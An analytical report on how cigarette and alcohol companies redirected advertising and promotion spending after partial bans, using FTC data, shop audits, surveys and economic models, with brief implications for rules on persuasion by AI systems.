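# How firms redirect persuasion after partial advertising bans, and what this implies for limits on AI influence

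## What is a partial advertising ban, and how can we tell whether persuasion has moved?

In 1971 the United States banned cigarette commercials on television and radio, but tobacco companies could still advertise cigarettes in print and on billboards.

A partial advertising ban closes some ways of promoting a product and leaves others lawful. A comprehensive ban covers all advertising, promotion and sponsorship, direct or indirect, so a comprehensive tobacco ban would cover a racing team in a cigarette brand's colours as well as a poster of the pack. Partial bans vary widely in what they cover. *The Effectiveness of Tobacco Marketing Regulations on Reducing Smokers’ Exposure to Advertising* (Kasza, Hyland and colleagues, 2011) describes a British law of 2002 that had closed print, broadcasting, billboards, the internet and free samples by 2003, but still had gaps for shop advertisements and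 direct mail in 2008.

The worry about partial bans is redirection, the movement of spending or tactics from a restricted form of persuasion to an unrestricted one. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024), which advise governments on the advertising ban in its tobacco treaty, say that a law against only some forms of direct advertising "inevitably" sends the industry's money into other forms. The guidelines treat this strong claim as a premise and give no figures for it. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and redirection is fairly hard to measure.

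### What a rule can attach to

A channel is the place or medium through which a message reaches people, such as television, a shop counter or a chat assistant. A channel rule forbids persuasion in a named place or medium, whatever the message. One example is Ireland's ban on alcohol advertising on public transport, which began in November 2019 (Critchlow and Moodie, 2021, *Awareness of alcohol marketing one year after initial implementation*).

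A content rule limits what a message may say or show, or which techniques it may use, wherever it appears. For example, according to Kasza and colleagues, Canada's Tobacco Act of 1997 generally banned lifestyle advertising, which links a product to an attractive way of living, but allowed informational advertising to adults. The act also banned billboard advertising outright, so one law can contain more than one kind of rule.

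An effect rule applies when persuasion affects, or is likely to affect, people's choices or welfare. An example would be a law against any shop practice likely to tempt children into buying cigarettes. Because the law would name no medium or wording, someone would have to judge the likely result of each practice. The tobacco treaty similarly covers any commercial communication with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, though the word "aim" adds a test of intention. Under that wording, WHO treats a shelf of cigarette packs as advertising, even if it carries no slogan.

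The point of sale is the shop where people buy the product, including its signs, shelves and displays. A price promotion is a discount, coupon or payment to a retailer that lowers what the customer pays. *How to Conduct Store Observations of Tobacco Marketing and Products* (Feld, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) gives "cents-off" offers and free packs with a purchase as examples. Brand sharing means using the branding of a restricted product to advertise an unrestricted one, as when a brewer advertises an alcohol-free beer under the name of its ordinary beer. (WHO calls this "brand stretching" and uses "brand sharing" for the reverse case, where a non-tobacco brand appears on tobacco.) Alibi marketing shows colours, slogans or logo fragments that recall a restricted brand without naming the product.

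### Money, exposure and behaviour

WHO reasons that because firms shift their spending, a partial ban has only a limited effect on tobacco consumption. The conclusion may be right, but the argument skips some steps. Whether the money moved, whether people's exposure to promotion fell, and whether their behaviour changed are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others.

If the money moves from television to billboards and people see as much advertising as before, smoking may not change, which is the outcome WHO has in mind. But a still billboard may persuade less well than a filmed commercial, in which case smoking falls even though spending and exposure have not fallen. If the money goes into discounts, people see fewer advertisements but pay less for a pack, and the lower price may keep them smoking. Discounts may also be a poor substitute for advertising, in which case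 smoking falls along with exposure.

Now suppose the firm keeps the money. Exposure may fall. Smoking then falls too if the advertising had been attracting new smokers, but total smoking stays the same if the advertising had only been moving smokers between brands. Exposure can also stay the same without new spending, because shop signs and branded packs are already in circulation. Smoking may then stay level too, or it may fall for a reason unrelated to the ban, such as a tax rise. This brings the total to eight combinations, all of them possible.

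Real figures also show advertising spending and sales moving in opposite directions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, publishes marketing and sales data from the largest cigarette manufacturers. According to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2021* (2023), spending on advertising and promotion rose from $7.84 billion to $8.06 billion while the number of cigarettes sold or given away fell by 6.7 percent. The spending may still have had an effect, since sales might have fallen faster without it, but these figures show that spending can't be used as a stand-in for smoking.

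### Five kinds of evidence

According to the National Cancer Institute's *Overview and Conclusions* (2008), the opening chapter of a US government monograph on tobacco and the media, no single method is likely to be enough to support a causal claim in this field, so researchers have to combine several. Five methods are relevant here.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
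| Company spending records | Money, by category | Hidden or redefined categories; other products and firms |
| Shop audits | Advertising, displays and prices in shops | Change over time; anything out of sight |
| Surveys of what people notice | Exposure, as people remember it | Frequency; channels not on the questionnaire |
| Internal company documents | Plans and motives | Whether the plan worked; papers that never became public |
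| Consumption data | Behaviour | The cause of a change; shifts in belief that come before it |

Spending records look like the most direct evidence of redirection, and for American cigarettes they are unusually good. The FTC has issued its reports since 1967 and legally compels the companies to answer. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) has a total of $8.01 billion, of which $5.74 billion went on price discounts paid to retailers and only $4.9 million on magazine advertising. (The report's own summary misprints the retailer figure as $1.14 billion, which is the amount for wholesalers. The US public health agency CDC uses the correct one.)

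However, when only one company spends money in a category, the FTC withholds the amount to protect that company's data and adds it to "Other". Newspaper advertising has been hidden this way since 2012. In 2020, the companies spent $11.9 million on promotional encounters with customers in shops open to minors, but the FTC withheld the 2021 figure because only one company was still spending in that category. This makes redirection harder to study, because the published tables would hide a lone firm's spending on a new channel.

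Definitions have also changed. Before 2002 the FTC had not said precisely what counted as "outdoor" advertising. In 1998 the major companies agreed to stop distributing branded items such as caps and T-shirts, yet some of them reported spending on these items for years afterwards. The FTC attributes this to misunderstandings, and has since deleted the category and reallocated the sums. Someone relying on the earlier tables would wrongly conclude that the companies had broken the agreement.

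"Point of sale" also has more than one definition. In the FTC's tables it covers only materials that companies display or hand out at the shop, excluding outdoor signs, and spending on these was $37.3 million in 2022. Including the discounts and allowances that companies paid to retailers brings the total to more than $6 billion. Lee, Henriksen and colleagues used a similarly broad definition in *A Systematic Review of Store Audit Methods for Assessing Tobacco Marketing*, which put American point-of-sale marketing spending for cigarettes and smokeless tobacco at $7.20 billion in 2010. Both definitions are defensible, but a reader who mixes them will mistake a change of definition for a huge shift in spending.

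The cigarette reports also give amounts in nominal dollars, so inflation can make a real cut look like steady spending, and the reporting companies have changed over the years. E-cigarettes are in a separate series, where CDC finds that the largest manufacturers' marketing spending grew from $197.8 million in 2015 to $859.4 million in 2021. Some of that growth could be redirection from cigarettes and some surely reflects a new product gaining customers, but the cigarette tables can't separate the two.

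In shop audits, trained observers visit a sample of shops with a checklist and record signs, displays, prices and discounts. Lee and colleagues reviewed 88 such studies and found that 73 percent observed shops at only one point in time, which seriously limits their ability to show whether advertising moved. *Point-of-sale tobacco advertising in Beirut, Lebanon following a national advertising ban* found cigarette advertising in 62 percent of 100 outlets after the ban, but this doesn't establish that the advertising had moved there, because it may have been there all along.

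Measurement quality also varies. Only 11 percent of the studies in the review reported how reliable their measures were, and 13 percent linked what was in the shops to anyone's smoking. Observers also miss what shopkeepers keep out of sight. In one study from 1990–1991, they saw single cigarettes on sale in 24.8 percent of shops, while clerks in 40.6 percent said they sold them. Feld and colleagues suggest that recording whether a sign is present is often enough, because counting takes time. That is sensible for a local health department, but it would not detect a shop's increase from one cigarette sign to twenty after a television ban.

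Surveys come closest to measuring exposure. They usually measure marketing awareness, the share of respondents who say they noticed a given kind of marketing in a recent period. Kasza and colleagues used interviews with 21,615 adult smokers in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States between 2002 and 2008. Interviewers asked whether the smokers had noticed tobacco advertising or promotion in each of a list of channels over the last six months. They asked about cigarette displays in shops only in the later waves, and the analysis left displays out, so it could not have detected a shift into the one form of promotion that every tobacco shop has.

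A further problem is that yes-or-no questions capture how many channels a person noticed but not how often, as *Awareness of alcohol marketing, ownership of alcohol branded merchandise* points out. Somebody who saw one beer poster all month gives the same answer as somebody who walked past one every morning, so the answers would not show the effect of a law that cut a person's exposure from daily to once a month.

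Awareness of marketing also depends on people's drinking habits. In *Where do adults see alcohol marketing?*, Critchlow, MacKintosh and Ford (2025) surveyed 6,021 adults in the United Kingdom and found that the odds of noticing brand names inside pubs, bars and clubs were 2.44 times as high for higher-risk drinkers as for lower-risk drinkers, presumably in part because higher-risk drinkers spend more time there. So awareness might fall because people are drinking less, even if the marketing hasn't changed. Kasza and colleagues faced a similar problem and dropped smokers from their analysis once they had quit. Timing can also distort a comparison. Critchlow and Moodie surveyed Irish adults in October 2019 and October 2020, and most people recalled some alcohol marketing both times. But the second survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people's routines had changed for reasons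 unrelated to the law.

Internal company documents are the only one of the five that can show intent. A memo proposing to spend the television budget on shop displays is evidence of intent to redirect persuasion, whereas a chart can show only that one kind of spending fell as the other rose. But the memo doesn't show whether the plan worked, and marketing departments have reasons to be optimistic about their own plans. The National Cancer Institute accepts this kind of analysis if researchers are open about their criteria for interpretation and their inferences are plausible in light of the other methods.

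Most people ultimately care about consumption, but changes in consumption are the hardest to attribute to a ban. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell from 4,345 in 1963 to roughly 1,654 in 2006. That period includes the 1971 ban, but also tax increases, indoor smoking laws and decades of bad news about lung cancer. The National Cancer Institute dates the start of the decline to the publicity around the Surgeon General's report of 1964, years before the commercials went off the air. A control group would help, but messages cross borders and it is hard to find people a campaign has not reached.

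Promotion may change people's beliefs and their sense of what is normal before it changes what they buy. A short study that measures only behaviour could therefore make slow media effects look weak. For the same reason, flat or falling sales in the year after a ban are poor evidence of whether it worked.

### Why the question arises for AI

Lawmakers are now choosing among the same kinds of rules for persuasion by AI systems. They could write a channel rule that forbids paid recommendations inside chat assistants. They could write a content rule that forbids a technique in every medium, such as software posing as a human friend to sell something. Or they could write an effect rule against any system likely to push people into choices that harm them, and leave regulators to work out when that has happened. If companies respond to a closed channel by moving to the next one, a rule about chat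 assistants may do little about the same persuasion in a search engine or a game. How justified that concern is depends partly on what tobacco and alcohol companies did when channels were closed to them, and on whether their persuasion still worked after it moved.

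## Why would a firm move its advertising budget instead of cutting it?

In *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, the economist Henry Saffer (1996) explains why a firm that can no longer advertise on television might spend the money elsewhere instead of keeping it, and why the money would then produce fewer sales than before. He starts from the response function, the relation between how much a firm advertises and how much it sells as a result. Sales rise with advertising, but each extra message adds less than the one before. In Saffer's illustration, 1,000 extra messages a week add 100 units to weekly sales if the firm already runs 5,000 messages, and perhaps 10 units if it already runs 50,000.

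Returns diminish within each medium too. The tenth beer commercial of an evening presumably persuades fewer people than the first. Saffer (2002) points out in *Alcohol Advertising and Youth* that media are also imperfect substitutes, so an advertiser gets the most from a budget by spreading it across several.

According to Saffer, firms first respond to a ban on some media by moving their existing budget into the media that are still open. The extra spending there brings diminishing returns, so any given budget sells less than it did before the ban. Saffer compares this to forcing the same traffic onto fewer roads. Firms may then spend more on advertising to win back the lost sales, or they may decide that each extra sale now costs too much and turn to price promotions. These are risky for a premium brand, because buyers may take a low price as a sign of low quality.

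The second step follows from diminishing returns, but the first doesn't. Saffer assumes that the budget stays the same, yet a firm would seem to have reason to spend less if the remaining media are already crowded. An invented example shows when it would move the money instead.

### A firm with a fixed budget

Suppose a cigarette company advertises on television, in magazines and in shops. Spending is in millions of dollars and sales are in millions of packs:

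sales = 3 × √(television spending) + 2 × √(magazine spending) + 1 × √(shop spending)

The square roots give each channel diminishing returns, so the company must quadruple its spending in a channel to double the sales from it. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 make television the strongest channel and shops the weakest.

The company has $14 million to spend. At the best split, the last dollar in each channel brings in the same number of sales, because otherwise the company could gain by moving a dollar. With square roots, this means spending in proportion to the squares of 3, 2 and 1. So $9 million goes to television, $4 million to magazines and $1 million to shops, and sales are 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 million packs. More generally, the best split always gives

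sales = √(budget × sum of the squares for the open channels)

Now suppose a law bans television advertising. The sum of squares falls from 14 to 5, and the company moves all of its television money, so that it spends $11.2 million on magazines and $2.8 million on shops. Sales still fall by 40 percent, to √(14 × 5), or about 8.4 million packs. If the company had kept the $9 million from its television budget instead of moving it, it would have sold only 5 million packs.

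If the law had banned shop advertising instead, sales would have fallen only to √(14 × 13), or about 13.5 million. The spending records would show complete redirection in both cases, so a regulator couldn't use them to tell which ban hurt the company more.

The order of bans also matters. Banning advertising in shops reduces the company's sales by about half a million packs if the other channels are open, but by 3.7 million if television and magazine advertising are already banned. Saffer similarly argues that each further ban does more damage as substitutes run out. This is the main theoretical argument for comprehensive bans, and it implies that a small effect from the first ban is poor evidence about what the last one would do.

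### A firm that can keep the money

Now suppose the company has no fixed budget and spends whatever maximises its profit. If it earns $2 on each pack before advertising costs, it should keep adding money to a channel until the last dollar spent there brings in exactly one dollar. With these numbers, it again chooses $9 million, $4 million and $1 million.

After the television ban, the most profitable amount to spend on magazine advertising is still $4 million, because in this example the return on it depends only on magazine spending. The same is true of shops. The company therefore keeps the $9 million it had spent on television, and sales fall to 5 million packs. If it had a fixed budget and moved that money to magazines and shops, sales would fall only to 8.4 million packs, but profit would be $2.7 million instead of $5 million.

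| Open channels | Sales if the budget stays at $14 million (millions of packs) | Spending if the company maximises profit ($ millions) | Spending needed to keep selling 14 million packs ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Television and magazines | 13.5 | 13 | 15.1 |
| Magazines and shops | 8.4 | 5 | 39.2 |
| Shops only | 3.7 | 1 | 196 |

So a firm needs some further reason to redirect its spending. One possible reason is that its total advertising budget doesn't respond to the ban, for example because head office sets the total and the marketing department only divides it up. *Measuring the Accountability of Advertising Expenses* (Giannakas, Karagiannis and Tzouvelekas, 2005) offers some support for this, citing older research in which individual firms kept a nearly fixed ratio of advertising to sales, perhaps as a rule of thumb under uncertainty.

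However, if the invented company fixed its ratio of advertising to sales instead of its budget, it would redirect money only temporarily. Suppose it always spends $1 for each pack it sold the year before. In the first year of the television ban it still spends $14 million and sells 8.4 million packs. The next year it spends $8.4 million and sells 6.5 million packs. It eventually settles at $5 million and 5 million packs, the same as the profit-maximising company.

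The other possible reason is that the channels substitute for one another, so that closing one raises the return on another. Suppose television and magazines reach the same smokers, and a magazine dollar does four-fifths of the work of a television dollar:

sales = 3 × √(television spending + 0.8 × magazine spending)

The profit-maximising company starts by spending $9 million on television and nothing on magazines, and sells 9 million packs. After a television ban, it spends $7.2 million on magazines and sells 7.2 million packs. Although it has no fixed budget, it moves most of the money. This is the case that should worry a regulator, because redirection also preserves most of the persuasion.

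Real media probably fall somewhere between the two formulas. *How Effective are Advertising Bans?* (Greiner and Sahm, 2011) presents a theoretical model of two competing television stations, in which banning advertising on one station reduces total advertising. Each station in the model suits some products better than others, so the remaining station is a poor replacement for some advertisers.

*The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) repeats Saffer's earlier suggestion that spending might rise after a ban, because firms may want to make up for lost sales. In the square-root examples, a profit-maximising company never raises its spending. To keep its old sales after the television ban, a company would have to spend $39.2 million, which is more than the $28 million it earns on 14 million packs. Raising spending can be profitable if the response function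 has a different shape. For example, a firm may have stopped advertising once nearly every customer had seen its message. If the remaining media reach people more slowly, it may be profitable to buy more advertisements to reach nearly every customer again.

### Rival firms

The examples so far involve only one company, but a few large firms dominate tobacco and alcohol. According to Saffer, such firms prefer to compete through advertising because a price war would reduce revenue for all of them, and a firm's share of the industry's advertising tends to match its share of the market. Tobacco and alcohol companies spend 6 to 9 percent of sales on advertising, by Saffer's figures, compared with about 3 percent for the average American firm. At those levels, more advertising by the whole industry may barely increase total consumption, even though each firm still gains by outspending the others.

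In a second invented example, two firms compete for customers worth $100 million in profit before advertising costs, and each firm's share of the customers equals its share of the advertising. In equilibrium, each firm spends $25 million and gets half the market. They would also get half each if both spent nothing, but a firm that stopped advertising alone would lose all its customers. If a law bans all advertising, total sales don't change and the market still splits in half, but each firm saves $25 million.

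A partial ban can leave total advertising spending unchanged. Suppose the law bans television advertising, but firms can still compete for the same customers in magazines. Even if a magazine advertisement is only a tenth as persuasive, both firms have the same handicap, so market shares still depend on who spends more. Each firm therefore moves its entire $25 million to magazines. If magazines can't reach those customers, the firms stop advertising to them and keep the money.

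Rivalry therefore makes large advertising budgets harder to interpret. Moody College of Communication's *On Alcohol and Advertising* describes research on the American market which found that spending on alcohol advertising in the media grew by more than 400 percent from 1971 to 2011, while drinking per person stayed roughly constant. The researchers concluded that advertising doesn't affect total consumption. Firms competing for market share would produce this pattern, but so would advertising that kept consumption from falling. American consumer prices also rose by more than 400 percent over those years, so if the spending figure isn't adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly grew.

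### Do advertising media substitute for one another?

American liquor companies voluntarily kept their advertisements off radio and television until 1996, when the industry decided to start using both. In *Media Substitution in Advertising*, Frank (2006) examined a sample of liquor brands from 1994 to 2004, before and after the change. Frank found the media "highly substitutable" and concluded that a partial ban, such as one on television advertising, would not reduce liquor sales.

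Frank's study uses a cost function, which gives the lowest advertising cost at which a brand can reach a given level of sales, for given media prices. Researchers use it to estimate how brands change their mix of media when prices change. If television gets more expensive and sales are held constant, television and magazines are substitutes if brands buy more magazine space and complements if they buy less. Seldon (2000), in *Media substitution and economies of scale in advertising*, had already pointed out that if media are substitutes, a broadcast ban on cigarette or alcohol advertising may be ineffective.

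Frank's finding is evidence that liquor companies could redirect their advertising, but it is much weaker evidence that a ban would not reduce sales, because the method holds sales constant. It estimates how a firm would reach its old sales target, not whether the firm would still want to. Suppose the first invented company has to keep its sales constant. If television prices rise by 1 percent, its purchases of magazine advertising rise by 2 percent relative to television, and a cost-function study would class the two as strong substitutes. Yet when the same company is free to choose its budget, it moves no money in response to a television ban, and its sales fall from 14 million packs to 5 million.

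A ban also differs from a small price rise, because brands may readily shift a little money from television to print when prices change and still find print a poor replacement for the whole television campaign. Frank didn't observe a ban. The liquor industry was gaining access to new media during the study, and its advertising and sales both grew substantially. By Saffer's reasoning, new media should make an existing budget more effective, so the arrival of television may have contributed to the growth in sales. That would count against the claim that taking television away would have no effect.

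Studies of other advertisers give less support to the idea that firms easily replace one medium with another. *Intermedia Substitutability and Market Demand by National Advertisers* (Silk, Klein and Berndt, 2001) examined eight kinds of national media in the United States from 1960 to 1994 and found slightly more substitution than complementarity, though both were weak. Its data combine all national advertisers, so strong substitution in a single industry might not show up. Media can be complements because a firm often uses several in one campaign, as when a poster reminds people of a commercial they have seen. When media are complements, a ban on one would also reduce spending on the others.

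*Substitution between Online and Offline Advertising* (He, Lopez and Liu, 2015) applied the same method to soft drinks, using monthly data on 52 American brands from 2005 to 2011, and found mixed results. Television and magazines were substitutes, with a 1 percent rise in the price of one accompanied by a 0.20 to 1.13 percent rise in purchases of the other. Online advertising was a complement to both, although less so over time. The price data are weak. He, Lopez and Liu had to construct monthly prices from annual estimates, and they describe using a price index for magazine publishers to fill in television prices and a broadcasting index to fill in magazine prices. This may be a slip in the write-up, but if they really swapped the indexes, the estimates are hard to trust.

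A more direct test is whether advertising in one channel works better where another is restricted. Goldfarb and Tucker (2010) ran this test in *Advertising Bans and the Substitutability of Online and Offline Advertising*, using 275 online campaigns for alcoholic drinks between 2001 and 2008. Websites randomly showed visitors either the alcohol advertisement or an unrelated one, and 61,580 people then said how likely they were to buy the product. Goldfarb and Tucker compared the 17 states that restricted outdoor alcohol advertising, such as billboards and shopfront signs, with the 33 that didn't.

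The online advertisement raised the share of people likely to buy by about 3.3 percentage points in states that restricted outdoor advertising (from 26.84 to 30.18 percent) and by about 2.1 points in states that did not (from 28.88 to 31.01 percent). This difference is what we would expect if online advertising substitutes for outdoor advertising, and it would give a firm a reason to move money online even without a fixed budget. It also provides evidence on online advertising, which was outside Frank's study; Goldfarb and Tucker describe that study as covering print, television and radio.

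The experiment randomised the advertisements but not the laws, so the states could differ in other ways. Goldfarb and Tucker partly address this with four local rule changes, which gave similar results from smaller samples. They also measured what people said immediately after seeing an advertisement, not what those people later bought. The extra effect was concentrated in products that few people had heard of. For well-known products, online advertising worked about equally well with and without the outdoor restrictions, so a company with a famous brand would have less reason to move its money online, unless it worried about what its rivals would do.

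## Where did American cigarette companies move their money after 1971 and 1998?

In 1970 American cigarette companies spent $361.0 million on advertising and promotion, including $219.8 million on television and radio commercials. Congress banned such commercials that year. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, President Nixon signed the law in April, but it was delayed until 2 January 1971 to accommodate certain televised events. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent $1.25 million on commercials on the last legal day, according to a newspaper report from the time cited in Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*.

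The companies then moved most of the money into print and billboards, much as Saffer's theory predicts. In 1998 they agreed to give up billboards too, and their total spending more than doubled over the next five years. The 1971 case is fairly clear evidence of redirection, but the later increase is much harder to attribute to limits on advertising. Most of it went into price promotions and payments to shops, at a time when taxes and cigarette prices were rising.

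### After the broadcast ban

In 1971, the first year of the broadcast advertising ban, cigarette companies cut their broadcast advertising by $215 million and spent $152 million more on other media, so they moved about 71 cents of each dollar they cut. These FTC figures leave out promotions such as free samples. Between 1970 and 1971, the companies raised their newspaper spending from $14.7 million to $59.3 million and their spending on billboards and posters from $11.7 million to $60.6 million. They also doubled their magazine spending, to $98.3 million. Total media advertising still fell by 20 percent, from $314.7 million to $251.6 million.

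Some of the growth in print and billboard advertising might have happened without the ban. But total media advertising had hardly changed since 1967, so such a large, sudden increase was probably not a coincidence.

Media spending stayed near $250 million for two more years and reached $306.8 million in 1974. In 1975 the FTC started collecting broader figures that included promotions, and the companies restated their 1970 spending on the new basis, so 1970 and 1975 are comparable. Most of the 60 percent jump from the old 1974 figure to the new 1975 figure is due to the change of definition.

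| Spending ($ millions) | 1970 | 1975 | 1975, in 1970 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 219.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 14.0 | 104.5 | 75.3 |
| Magazines | 50.0 | 131.2 | 94.6 |
| Outdoor | 7.3 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Shop materials | 11.7 | 35.3 | 25.5 |
| Promotional allowances (mainly payments to shops and wholesalers) | 33.8 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Everything else | 24.4 | 63.9 | 46.1 |
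| Total | 361.0 | 491.3 | 354.3 |

Before adjusting for inflation, the companies' total spending was 36 percent higher in 1975 than in 1970, but consumer prices had risen by about 39 percent, so real spending was about 2 percent lower. In real terms, the companies had moved nearly three-quarters of the old broadcast budget to newspapers, magazines and outdoor advertising, and most of the rest to other categories. They were also selling more cigarettes, 603 billion in 1975 compared with 534 billion in 1970, so real spending per cigarette was 13 percent lower. Total real spending passed its 1970 level in 1976, when it was about a fifth higher.

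The economist Shi Qi studied the same episode in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2011), using company data that became public through tobacco lawsuits. Qi describes a sharp fall in advertising spending after the ban, then a recovery to above the old level within five years. Qi calls this puzzling because simple static models, in which companies respond to current conditions without regard to the past or future, can't produce it. In the square-root example, the profit-maximising company cuts its budget after a television ban and never has a reason to restore it.

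Qi therefore built a model in which a few large companies adjust their advertising to one another over time. The version published in the RAND Journal of Economics, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74 percent of the increase in spending after the ban to industry dynamics and the other 26 percent to learning, presumably about how to advertise without television and radio. These percentages apply to the recovery, not the original fall, and a model that included a third cause could produce different ones. Still, the slow return of spending suggests that a regulator who looked only at 1971 would have underestimated how much money the companies would eventually redirect.

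Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that demand for cigarettes became less responsive to advertising and more responsive to price after the ban. Smokers also became more likely to stay with their usual brand, which Holak and Reddy attribute to people no longer hearing about new brands and trying them. That would help established companies keep their customers and make it harder for newcomers to win any.

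By 1975 the companies were spending nearly as much on advertising as before the ban, but that advertising was probably less persuasive overall. The evidence for this loss is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and other things changed in the same years, so the size of the loss is uncertain. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) also finds that spending moved to print, but it finds no statistically significant effect of advertising on demand before or after the ban. It does find that advertising stimulated competition between the companies before 1971. If advertising mainly moved smokers between brands, a brand's advertising could have become less effective after the ban even though total demand for cigarettes responded little to advertising in either period. An insignificant estimate can also come from noisy data, so Gallet's result doesn't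 show that the old commercials had no effect on smoking.

### The anti-smoking messages that disappeared

Anti-smoking messages also lost airtime. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, required stations to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. In 1967 it applied this rule to cigarette commercials, so stations that ran them had to give free airtime to messages about the dangers of smoking. That obligation ended when the commercials did. A 1979 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the anti-smoking messages left the air with the commercials, and presents the ban as a case of an industry using regulation to its own advantage.

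The lost broadcast budget therefore overstates what the companies lost. The ban took away their strongest medium, but it also removed the most prominent reply to their advertising, the anti-smoking messages. The newspapers and magazines that gained the money had no similar duty to print a reply. It is hard to tell from sales how much this mattered. The anti-smoking messages ran in both 1969 and 1970, but cigarette sales fell by 2.3 percent in 1969 and rose by 1.1 percent in 1970. Sales rose by another 2.4 percent in 1971.

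### After the 1998 settlement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states, which had sued them over the cost of treating smokers. The agreement banned cartoons in advertising, transit advertising, most outdoor advertising, product placement, branded merchandise, most sponsorships, and free samples outside adult-only venues (Levy, Liber and colleagues, 2022, *Follow the money*). Billboards had to come down by 24 April 1999. The companies could still advertise in magazines, newspapers and shops, send direct mail and offer discounts.

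The settlement also paid for anti-smoking messages, whereas the 1971 ban had ended them. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) forecast in *Tobacco Advertising* that the outdoor ban would probably not change advertising spending or smoking very much, but that $1.5 billion of public education over five years could reduce tobacco use by about 2 percent. They were right that spending wouldn't fall, but total advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003.

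| Spending ($ millions, not adjusted for inflation) | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor and transit | 334.9 | 59.4 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Magazines | 281.3 | 377.4 | 294.9 | 172.9 |
| Newspapers | 29.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 31.7 |
| Shop materials | 290.7 | 329.4 | 347.0 | 284.3 |
| Direct mail | 57.8 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 133.9 |
| Promotional allowances | 2,878.9 | 3,543.0 | 3,914.0 | 4,452.7 |
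| Retail offers, such as a free pack with a purchase | 1,555.4 | 2,559.9 | 3,453.4 | 4,761.8 |
| Total, including categories not listed | 6,733.2 | 8,237.6 | 9,592.6 | 11,216.2 |

The companies cut their outdoor and transit spending by $276 million in 1999. That year they spent $193 million more on magazines, newspapers, shop materials and direct mail, an increase equal to 70 percent of the cut. This is almost the same share as in 1971, and it is what we would expect from companies looking for the nearest substitute for billboards. *A longitudinal study of externally visible cigarette advertising on retail storefronts* cites research that found a significant increase in cigarette advertising in magazines with many young readers just after the 1998 settlement.

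The increase in print advertising didn't last. By 2001 the companies were spending 39 percent less on magazines than in 1998. Their combined spending on magazines, newspapers, shop materials and direct mail had also fallen slightly below its 1998 level, even though spending on direct mail had more than doubled.

The companies kept some of their money in live promotion. Their spending on public entertainment rose from $249 million in 1998 to $312 million in 2001. The FTC then started to count events in adult-only venues, such as bar nights and concerts, separately from events open to everyone. The companies spent $34.1 million on general-audience events in 2002 and only about $0.1 million in 2004, but they still spent $214 million in adult-only venues in 2005. The adult-only figures may include more than entertainment, because the FTC later learned that companies had been counting ordinary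 promotional encounters with customers in this category.

Redirected money can't account for most of the growth in the total budget. Before the settlement, the companies spent $335 million a year on outdoor and transit advertising. Moving all of it would have supplied only 4 percent of the $8.4 billion increase between 1998 and 2003. The rest presumably came from sales revenue, and the companies must have had some other reason for spending it.

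### What changed in the shops

Shops were an obvious place for cigarette companies to move their billboard advertising. Wakefield, Terry and colleagues (2000) used observations of 3,464 tobacco retailers in 191 communities across the United States in *Changes at the Point-of-Sale for Tobacco Following the 1999 Tobacco Billboard Ban*. Trained observers spent about ten minutes in each shop between 16 February and 23 June 1999, recording signs, promotions and branded objects such as clocks and shopping baskets. They visited 1,484 shops before the billboard deadline and 1,980 on or after it.

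| Share of shops (percent) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any tobacco advertising inside | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Any tobacco advertising outside | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| At least five outside advertisements, or one more than a foot wide or high | 34.9 | 42.4 |
| Any tobacco promotion | 43.3 | 52.1 |
| Cents-off offer | 32.3 | 40.5 |
| Gift with purchase | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Any branded object | 65.9 | 72.8 |

All these increases were statistically significant after Wakefield and colleagues adjusted for shop type and size, how urban the area was, and whether the state had a tobacco control programme. They found no significant change in advertising in the car parks of shops that sold petrol, or in advertisements placed at a child's height.

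The survey's main weakness is that it covered each shop only once, so it compares different shops. Adjusting for shop type helps, but the shops visited later could still differ in other ways. The follow-up lasted only two months, and there was no control group because the ban was national. On the other hand, the survey could have missed part of the increase, because the companies had known about the deadline since November and may have started filling shops with signs before the first visits.

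The existing growth in shop promotion can't easily explain the results. According to Wakefield and colleagues, spending on it had grown from $856 million in 1987 to $2.74 billion in 1997, or about 12 percent a year. At that rate, spending would grow by about 2 percent in two months, whereas the share of shops with a promotion grew by about 20 percent. A trade body for shop advertisers had also reported large increases in shop advertising by Philip Morris and expected the billboard ban to bring its members millions of dollars. The trade body had an interest in saying so, but its report is at least some evidence of what people selling the advertising thought was happening.

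The signs are better evidence of redirection than the cents-off offers. A shopfront sign does roughly the same job as a billboard, while a discount could also be a response to higher cigarette prices.

Celebucki and Diskin studied the same 556 Massachusetts shops in early 1998 and late 2000, which avoided the problem of comparing different shops. Their observers counted the cigarette advertisements visible from outside. The total rose by 9 percent, which was not quite statistically significant. At petrol stations, including those with small shops, there was a statistically significant rise of 56 percent. (The paper's discussion section gives 150 percent, which doesn't match its results.) Petrol stations have large plots and often stand alone, so they are probably the closest substitute for billboards that cigarette companies can still use.

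If billboard money had moved to shop signs, we would expect the brands that had relied on billboards to lead the increase. Signs for Marlboro, Camel and Kool, which had all spent heavily on billboards, nearly tripled on petrol station buildings. But Camel signs became less common outside liquor shops, and across all the shops, the only significant overall increase was for a group of other brands. Celebucki and Diskin ran 120 comparisons, of which about six would be significant by chance. They found 27 significant results, 16 increases and 11 decreases. This suggests companies were choosing locations more than adding signs everywhere.

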